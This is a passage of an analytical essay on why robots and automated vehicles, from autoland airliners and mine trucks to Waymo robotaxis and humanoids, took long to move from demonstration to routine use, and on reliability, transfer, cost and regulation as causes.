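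Airlines introduced automatic landing in stages. On 10 June 1965, a Trident carrying 80 passengers to Heathrow became the first airliner in scheduled service to level off automatically before touchdown, *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) reported. The weather was fair, so the pilots could see the runway and correct an error. In January 1969, a French Caravelle with 56 people aboard made the first automatic landing with passengers in real fog, at Paris Orly, according to TravelUpdate's *Which airline made the world’s first autoland in passenger service?* The Caravelle had only one autopilot, and *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a discussion among aviation enthusiasts, attributes its approval partly to the aircraft's gentle landing characteristics.

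Automatic landing took longer to enter routine use in Britain than ministers had hoped. In March 1964 one told Parliament that the Trident and VC10 airliners should be able to use suitably equipped airports in poor visibility by 1969 (Hansard, 1964). By February 1971 the Trident could land automatically in fairly poor visibility, but its captain still had to see the runway from a height of at least 100 feet, according to *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971). The Trident was cleared for thicker fog in 1972.

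The VC10's autopilots never reached routine use for landing in thick fog. They often disconnected when nothing was seriously wrong. When the first one disconnected, the second was frequently slightly out of step with it, and the jolt of the changeover made the second disconnect too. Lumsden reports that modifications never reduced the disconnection rate enough for such landings, and British Airways gave up on the system in 1973.

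The airline also had little use for the VC10's system because the aircraft flew mainly to places where fog was rare. The Trident served foggy European cities and used its system far more often. Runways also limited the VC10's use of the system. Its operator had expected the lack of suitable radio guidance on the ground to be a greater limit than its aircraft or crews.

### Mine haul trucks

Driverless mine trucks became safe mostly because mines kept people out of their way. Caterpillar demonstrated driverless trucks in the mid-1990s. In 2008 the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu supplied the first commercial fleet, to a copper mine in Chile, and the mining company Rio Tinto began using Komatsu's trucks in Western Australia.

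A central computer gives each truck a route over roads that the mine has surveyed, and reserves the stretch ahead of it. Every vehicle with a driver carries a device that reports its position. If the vehicle's predicted path crosses a truck's, the truck slows or stops. Radar and laser sensors scan for anything missing from the computer's data, and workers can stop the trucks by radio. A truck that loses its connection also stops, which is usually safe because the computer can hold back the trucks behind it.

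These restrictions greatly reduce how reliable the sensors need to be. Suppose a truck fails to detect one person in 10,000. On a city street where it met 100 people an hour, it would miss someone about once every 100 hours. In a mine where a person without a tracking device strayed into its path once every 1,000 hours, it would miss someone about once every ten million hours.

The system still depends on people knowing what the trucks will do. In August 2014, a driverless truck in Western Australia turned across the path of a water truck whose driver had not expected the turn. The driverless truck detected the other vehicle but could not stop in time. The state's mine safety regulator faulted how the mine managed road changes and kept drivers informed, problems that better sensors on the truck would not have fixed.

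The mining company Rio Tinto said that each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a conventional truck in 2017, at about 15% lower cost. Even so, adoption was slow. The research firm GlobalData counted about 1,000 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022 and 2,000 in 2024. A mine has to survey its roads, equip its other vehicles and install a reliable radio network before the first truck can start.

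### From Pittsburgh to Phoenix

Driverless cars had to solve a harder problem, because a city can't give every pedestrian a tracking device. According to a team member's recollection in The Robot Report, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in July 1995 in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%.

The figure makes the car sound closer to driverless than it was. The car used video to find and follow the road, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to *Navlab 5*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. They also steered for the other 52 miles. If they steered for half a mile at a time, they had to take the wheel about every 27 miles.

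The American defense research agency DARPA then organized three races for driverless cars. In the first, in the Mojave Desert in 2004, the best car got about seven miles along a 142-mile course. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, the cars had to handle intersections and other traffic on a closed air base, and Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won.

Google hired several people from these teams and started its own project, now Waymo, in 2009. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls riding in one of its cars on a California freeway in 2012. The public could first hail one with no one in the driver's seat in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

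Cars in the desert race improved enormously in a year, but it took another 15 years to reach a taxi service. A car needed only one good run to win the race and would merely lose if it got stuck, while a taxi has to complete almost every trip, among people who have not agreed to take part in a test.

Growth since then has been faster. Waymo had an estimated 1,836 cars in five cities in August 2025, and about twice as many a year later. But its cars are still only about one in 75,000 of America's nearly 300 million vehicles.

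### Forecasts and outcomes

Engineers and executives have usually expected robots sooner than they came. The table compares some prominent forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's team: fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years | 1995 | 2005–2015 | Public driverless service in 2020 |
| Ford: cars without steering wheels, built in volume for ride services | 2016 | 2021 | Never launched; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
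| Elon Musk: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2016 | 2017 | Not done by then |
| GM: large-scale robotaxi service in cities | 2017 | 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and lost its funding in 2024 |
| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | None by then; about 30 in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each |
| Musk: at least 1,000 Optimus humanoids working at Tesla | 2024 | 2025 | Musk said in January 2026 that they were not yet doing significant factory work |

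The prediction by Pomerleau's team came closest, with its latest date off by five years. In 2015, Pomerleau told Carnegie Mellon University that commercial autonomous vehicles were probably another five or ten years away, which proved right for robotaxis.

Musk's forecast of a coast-to-coast drive came partly true eight years late. At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported that his car had driven from Los Angeles to South Carolina while he sat in the driver's seat and never took over.

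Short-range forecasts were not much more accurate. In October 2025 Musk said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. A month later he spoke of doubling the fleet, which would have brought it to about 60, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Musk had also aimed to build about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, but Tesla did not publish how many it built.

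The same scorecard lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of those as fulfilled, even late. His standard is strict, because he does not consider a taxi driverless if it can get help from a remote person. A more lenient judge might count some as fulfilled late.

Executives who promise a product are also raising money and recruiting staff, so their forecasts may be sales pitches as much as honest estimates. But people unlike Musk have also been optimistic about robots. Brooks's own company, Rethink Robotics, launched a two-armed robot called Baxter in 2012 at about $22,000, hoping to bring robots to small factories that had never used one. The springs in Baxter's joints made it safe to stand beside but too imprecise for many jobs. The company closed in 2018 after selling thousands of Baxters and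 a more precise successor, Sawyer.

Some of Rethink's robots proved durable, but the company did not find enough buyers to survive. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, when its owner shut it down in late 2025.

### Grading Brooks

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with specific dates about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, and he has graded them every year since. He now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, but his predictions are clear enough for others to check.

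Many of the predictions Brooks made on January 1, 2018 have held up. He said that driverless taxis would not operate in ten major American cities before 2025, and Waymo had reached only five by the end of 2025. He also said they would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. He marked that prediction correct early, in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because Waymo would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also marked two other predictions correct early: that robots would not carry packages from a van into a house before 2028, and that they would not help elderly people bathe and get out of bed before then.

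His least accurate prediction was that no robotaxi service in a major American city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked before 2032. By the start of 2025, he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this," eight years ahead of his date.

Brooks does not count this as a plain error, because Waymo's cars sometimes need remote help and don't always stop exactly where the passenger asks. The objection about where the cars stop has some merit. The one about remote help is harder to accept, because in 2026 he relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction to include services that use it. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, it would be wrong. He had also predicted that even a simpler driverless taxi would not arrive before 2021, but Waymo's Phoenix service began a few months before then, although it started in the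 suburbs.

The form of Brooks's predictions also favors him. Most say that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, so he is right if it happens late or never. Choosing a later year makes such a prediction safer. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share was under 8.5% in 2025, so the prediction will almost certainly be correct, even though Brooks himself says it was probably "wildly optimistic."

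He has done worse on predictions that something will happen by a given year, which are a harder test. He expected some major city to reserve an area for driverless cars by 2031, but now thinks this prediction is in grave danger of failing. He also expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and these have not happened.

He can also underestimate how fast a technology spreads once it works. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He says he did not foresee this growth.

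### Skeptics who were wrong

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made a more fundamental mistake about driving. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they used a driver turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of work that computers would struggle to do. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules, because the driver takes in so much at once.

In 2004, the best car in a desert race for driverless vehicles managed seven miles. By 2010, Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over. Today, Waymo's cars compare especially well with human drivers at intersections.

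Levy and Murnane were largely right that nobody could write all the rules by hand, but they wrongly assumed that a computer would need them. Like many arguments that a task is impossible, theirs showed only that one method wouldn't work. Engineers could train networks on examples instead.

Even so, a public driverless service did not open until 16 years after their book, so the book would not have badly misled someone deciding in 2004 whether to train as a taxi driver.

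### Choosing cases and dates

Seven technologies are too few to support a general rule, especially since all of them are well known. People remember robots that eventually succeeded or failed spectacularly, and forget those that never left the laboratory. In August 1997, for example, cars drove themselves in close formation along a freeway in San Diego as part of a federal program. The government soon stopped funding the program, and no American freeway has a lane reserved for driverless cars. Including such cases would lengthen the average wait or leave it open-ended. Including machines that spread quickly without attracting attention would shorten it.

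The length of the wait also depends on the starting date. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich by 1987, and in the 1990s one of his cars drove from Germany to Denmark at up to 111 miles an hour, according to Roos. The wait for robotaxis is 33 years if counted from 1987 instead of 1995, and 13 years if counted from the 2007 race, the first with traffic.

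| Technology | Possible starting points | Years to first service |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 1987, 1995 or 2007 | 33, 25 or 13 |
| Driverless metros | 1928 (unmanned test in Berlin) or 1952 | 53 or 29 |
| Automatic landing | 1945 or 1964 (first by the Trident) | 24 or 5 |

Measured from the latest starting points, the passenger-carrying machines no longer look consistently slower than the others. Automatic landing would have taken five years, less than half as long as mine trucks. The later dates are fairer if a demonstration must include most of what the service will need. The 1995 minivan, for example, did not brake by itself, so it hardly showed that a car could drive itself.

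The table offers some evidence that the wait between demonstration and routine use is not getting shorter. Warehouse robots in the 2000s took about as long to enter service as factory robots did around 1960, and robotaxis took about as long as automatic landing. When a reader suggested to Brooks that the wait was shrinking, he replied bluntly that people make the same mistake about every new technology. He thinks that a new idea needs 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration and that even software then usually takes 20 years or more to spread.

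Recent cases can also make adoption look faster than it is. Suppose that half of all robots take five years to enter routine use, the other half take 25, and these times never change. Of the robots first demonstrated in 2015, only the fast half would be in use by 2026. Anyone who looked only at the robots in use would conclude that the wait had fallen to five years, because the slow half would still look like laboratory projects.

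There is better evidence that a technology spreads faster once one company has made it work. Waymo took five years to go from one metropolitan area to five, and planned to add five more in 2026. It can reuse software and procedures from the last city in each new one. A learned policy that worked in one factory might spread in the same way, but only to factories similar enough for it to keep working.

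## Is reliability the main constraint, or do capability, cost and regulation explain the delay?

Reliability explains much of the delay for machines that can already do their job, such as driverless cars. It explains less of the delay for robots that handle objects in homes and on building sites, because they still cannot do most tasks once the objects or surroundings change. Cost and regulation also cause delays, but both depend partly on how often machines fail.

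### The case for reliability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, even if its capabilities improve quickly. They had earlier collected about 50 examples of machine learning used to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason for this reliance on simple methods, because testers struggle to anticipate every condition that a complex model will meet.

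A sepsis warning tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were ones doctors had already recognized.

Danger also slows learning from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this process took over two decades because developers could not safely put an unproven car into heavy traffic to see what it would get wrong.

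Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan summarize their tests of software agents in *New Paper*. They estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting must be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before people can stop worrying about which attempts will fail, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

The New Lines Institute (2026) goes further, arguing that learned models have not met the standard for safety-critical use because nobody can guarantee their performance. Waymo is a counterexample. It cannot guarantee how its software will behave either, but its cars injure people far less often than human drivers do. A long record can substitute for a guarantee when failures happen often enough to measure their rate.

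In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on reliability and also on the time it takes to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulation.

### Why robots don't do the harmless jobs

If fear of harm were the main limit, robots should have spread first to jobs in which they can hardly hurt anyone. The table lists Epoch AI's judgment of how far robots have progressed on various tasks, along with the harm a mistake could do in each. The harm estimates are rough and are not Epoch AI's.

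| Task | Possible harm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Driving passengers | Death | In commercial use |
| Inspecting pipes and cables underwater | Damage to equipment | In commercial use |
| Carrying a person through a large building | Injury | Pilot projects |
| Delivering food along streets | Injury | Pilot projects |
| Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | Slight | Works in the laboratory |
| Watering plants, taking out the trash | Slight | Major limits even in the laboratory |
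| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Slight | Early research |

Self-driving cars that could kill someone carry paying passengers, while a humanoid from the Chinese company MindOn pours somewhat randomly when it waters plants, sometimes onto the leaves or the floor. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if fear of harm explained the delay. Few people would be afraid to let the humanoid try, but its owners would stop using it because it does the job badly.

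Epoch AI's explanation is that robots need less precision to move around than to handle objects. A robot can be ten centimeters off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. This is also a kind of error tolerance, though it concerns imprecision rather than injury.

Households don't demand anything close to 99.9% reliability either. Epoch AI estimates that a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market even at about $20,000. A cleaner's visit costs $175 on average in America, so a family with a weekly cleaner would recover the robot's price in a little over two years. These robots still have no mass market despite the lower requirement, so something other than the need to prove extreme safety must be holding them back.

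### Why demonstrations don't lead straight to use

Driverless cars could handle traffic on a closed course in 2007, but the public could not hail one until 2020. In between, developers worked mostly on situations that a good demonstration could avoid. If capability alone were the limit, a successful demonstration should have led quickly to unattended use.

Surgery is a less clear case, because what looks like a lack of reliability may partly be a lack of capability. Ajay Kulkarni, who runs the data company Tiger Data, argues in Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* that a learned policy has already sutured tissue with a da Vinci robot, so only a lack of reliability keeps surgeons at the controls. But success on prepared tissue does not show that the policy can handle the breathing and bleeding of a live patient.

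Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since 1969, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Forces That Shape AI's Uneven Progress* attributes the fact that they still have pilots to human, legal and cultural constraints rather than capability. Passengers do want someone in the cockpit, but pilots are also there for emergencies that nobody foresaw, and a routine automatic landing is little evidence that software could handle those.

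### New objects and places

Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. If that is right, robots should do well where engineers can keep the surroundings constant and poorly elsewhere, which fits the success of warehouse picking. It also fits a Google DeepMind experiment in which a robot learned to lace shoes from human demonstrations. The robot succeeded 70% of the time in an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time in a messier version after 3,000.

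Tidying bedrooms offers a direct test, because transfer to new homes has improved while reliability has lagged. Physical Intelligence trained a policy on data from around 104 homes, and the company says it can put things away and make beds in homes it has never seen. It performed nearly as well in those homes as a model trained on them, but it still often fails on the first try. Epoch AI ranks tidying among the household tasks closest to real use, which supports Epoch's emphasis on transfer, but robots still don't do it commercially.

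Reliability and capability also overlap as explanations. Engineers define reliability under stated conditions, so a robot that folds towels correctly 99% of the time in one laundry but 60% of the time in others is reliable only under narrow conditions. The distinction matters mainly for what a developer should fix. A robot that fails in new settings needs more varied training, while one that fails in a fixed setup may need a better camera, gripper or retry procedure.

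Tests of software agents support the same conclusion. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on a structured customer service test, but hardly any on a test of open-ended research tasks. They suggest that the structured test leaves fewer ways to fail, though the tests differ in other ways too.

### Touch and hands

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla planned to teach their robots largely from video of people's hands, but video does not record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and took four times as long, although she could still see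 the matches and feel the forces in her muscles.

Brooks also disputes the analogy with speech recognition, image labeling and language models. Those systems learned from huge datasets, but engineers first converted the data into forms that earlier work on human hearing, vision or language had shown to be useful. Nobody has an equivalent way to record and replay touch. He therefore expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

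If Brooks is right, robots without good touch sensing will fail at delicate work, but the evidence so far is mixed. Physical Intelligence took its "Olympic" tasks from a list Brooks cites of fifteen everyday challenges for humanoids, drawn up by his colleague Benjie Holson. One of the tasks was turning a key, which Holson called especially hard without force sensing. Vision was evidently enough for a demonstration, but the robots may need touch to raise their average from 52% to 99%. Xiaomi has put touch sensors in its factory robots' fingertips, which is consistent with this.

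### Cost and regulation

Hardware is expensive, and it may not get cheaper the way electronics did. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks thinks today's machines may be about four times as large as human-scale work requires, so their price might fall by a factor of four, but not exponentially.

Improving reliability can save more than cutting hardware prices. Suppose a humanoid costs $130,000, Epoch AI's price for Figure's, and works 6,000 hours a year for three years. The hardware then costs about $7.20 an hour, and cutting its price to a quarter would save $5.40 of that. Now suppose an attendant costs $30 an hour and can handle at most 2.6 robots at a 90.2% success rate or 12.7 at 98%, the limits given earlier. Human help then costs about $11.50 per robot-hour at the lower rate and $2.40 at the higher, so Xiaomi's improvement from 90.2% to 98% would save $9.10 per robot-hour.

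Integration problems are harder to explain as reliability problems. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, reported in DirectIndustry's *Physical AI Leaves the Lab*, 79% of organizations were working on physical AI in some way, but only 27% were deploying or expanding it. Manufacturers have to connect robots to old equipment, gather usable data and meet safety rules before they know whether the investment will pay off, so even dependable robots can spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up clearly in productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and work around it.

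Regulation alone does not explain the delay, because some robots that need little permission have spread while others have not. Hospitals can buy linen carts that the FDA does not review, and these have spread. Laundry robots have not, although a company can generally sell one without anything like the clearance that a surgical robot needs.

Regulation does hold back machines that can seriously hurt people. California banned driverless freeway trips, for example, but it did so in response to repeated errors in construction zones, so both regulation and unreliability contributed to that delay. Regulation is a separate cause when it would block a machine already shown to be safe enough, or when the only acceptable proof of safety costs more than the revenue the machine could generate.

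### Is reliability just capability in rare situations?

A skeptic could reply that unreliable robots just can't handle the hard cases yet. On this view, a driverless car enters a closed lane because it can't understand cones, and the mistake can be explained without a separate property called reliability. Rabanser and colleagues answer that reliability stops being a separate property only when an agent is perfect, and that developers keep giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

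The reply describes many software failures well, but it is less apt for inconsistency, in which a machine fails at a task it has just completed. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and uses a different one each time.

The capability explanation also leaves out the need to prove reliability. Two identical self-driving cars have the same capability, even if one has been driven a thousand miles and the other a billion. A regulator could reasonably approve only the second, because nobody yet knows how the first will behave.

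Greater capability doesn't settle who is responsible for errors either. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. A hospital that buys a surgical robot as good as a human surgeon still needs to know who will pay when the robot makes a mistake.

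Parts wear out however capable the policy is. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Kulkarni adds that hands driven by artificial tendons break and are hard to calibrate. Hardware failures matter more as software improves. At Xiaomi's pace, raising the success rate from 98% to 99.98% would increase the time between failures from about an hour to about 106 hours. If a hand then broke every 100 hours on average, the robot would stop about every 51 hours, and further improvements to the policy could at most double that.

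### The march of nines

How long the delay lasts depends on how fast error rates fall. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress is a "march of nines", where each nine is a further step in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work" and estimated that Tesla gained two or three in his roughly five years there.

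Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, although extending their measured trend in a straight line would make agents perfectly reliable in about three years. Werner Kraus of the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA told DirectIndustry that the step from 99% to 99.9% can take a disproportionately large engineering effort. That is consistent with the two steps taking equal effort, because the second gains only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 9 for the first.

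Measured rates of progress vary widely. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 26% to under 3% in roughly six years. That is about one nine, or a tenfold reduction in errors. Xiaomi's reported cut from 9.8% to 2% took four months, or about one nine every six months. But the company was improving one job at one station, and early failures are often the easiest to fix.

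Later nines are likely to be harder because failures become rarer and so take longer to collect. Suppose engineers need to see 100 failures to find the main causes. The sorting arm from the earlier examples makes 2,880 picks per shift, so at a 1% failure rate it produces 100 failures in three and a half shifts. At 0.1% this takes 35 shifts, and at 0.01% it takes 347. Butler and Finelli found the same pattern in flight software. Equal effort per nine is therefore plausible only if developers gain about ten times as much operating experience with each additional nine, or learn to produce rare failures deliberately.

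A single fix can also remove a whole class of failures, which would make a nine of reliability take unusually little work to gain, or introduce a new fault that lowers reliability by a nine. Karpathy's rule is a useful warning against extrapolating from a demonstration, but it is too rough to predict a date from.

### Time horizons in software

Software offers better data on how success falls as tasks get longer. The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate, but only about three hours for an 80% success rate.

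In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for such gaps. If an agent is equally likely to make a mistake that ends the task in failure in every minute, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, as the survival of a machine with a constant failure rate does over time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T). The 80% horizon is then about T/3, the 99% horizon about T/70, and the 99.9% horizon about T/700.

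The table applies Ord's model to a 50% horizon of 16 hours, except in the last column, which uses an S-shaped curve of the kind METR fits to its data. That curve passes through points at 16 hours and three hours.

| Success rate | Longest task under Ord's model | Longest task under the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
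| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |

Ord's model overestimates the 80% horizon. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an AI fails the hard ones early and then does comparatively well on the rest. The lower rows in both columns are guesses, because METR has far too few tasks to measure 99.9% reliability. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

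For robots, the comparison is only suggestive. A sorting arm does thousands of short tasks rather than one long one, and the time a person takes to grip a wet glass is a poor measure of how hard it is for a robot. A robot may also recover from a mistake, in which case its risk is not a constant chance of fatal error. Ord noted that people's success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than his model predicts, which may be because people can catch their mistakes.

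In this model, a tenfold longer horizon adds one nine to the success rate on a task of fixed length. If horizons doubled every four months, which is close to recent estimates for software, each nine would take about 13 months. Exponential progress would therefore add nines at a steady rate, as in Karpathy's "march of nines", but roughly twice as fast as he remembers from Tesla.

### The case for rapid change

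Robots may be able to keep up that pace because they can share what they learn. A hundred sorting arms collect failures a hundred times as fast as one, which cuts the 347 shifts in the earlier example back to about three and a half. A fleet that doubles every year, as Waymo's recently has, gains ten times as much experience per month after 3.3 years. If developers turned that experience into improvements efficiently, growth would supply the data for one more nine of reliability in that time, but the first fleet has to be useful enough for someone to pay for it.

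Simulation can save time too. DirectIndustry reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn cut deployment times by 40% using simulated copies of its production lines, and that its AI-powered robots reduced error rates by 25%. The time saving is substantial, but the reduction in errors is only about an eighth of a nine on a logarithmic scale, where a full nine is a tenfold reduction.

AI could also do more of the engineering, such as sorting failure logs, writing fixes and designing tests. Suppose a new release takes six weeks of engineering and four weeks of trials on real robots. Making the engineering ten times faster would shorten the cycle from ten weeks to 4.6, slightly more than doubling the pace of releases. Larger gains would also require shorter trials.

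Slow progress can still lead to human-level AI soon by historical standards. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* responds to Karpathy's view that human-level AI is about a decade away by pointing out that ten years is still not much time, and that slow adoption only delays the same outcome by some years.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that physical production could grow extremely fast once AI can do all mental work. At first AI would direct human workers, so this growth wouldn't depend on reliable robots. Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with current physical technology, this robot economy could double in size about once a year.

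A factory without people would also have a much higher error tolerance. A robot that swung its arm the wrong way could damage equipment but not injure anyone, so strict limits on dangerous failures would matter less. Task failures would matter more, because nobody would be there to free a jammed gripper or replace a worn finger. Robots would have to repair one another faster than they broke down. The estimate of yearly doubling assumes AI good enough to run the factory and handle these repairs, so it shows how fast robots could multiply after developers had solved most of the reliability problem, not how soon they will solve it.
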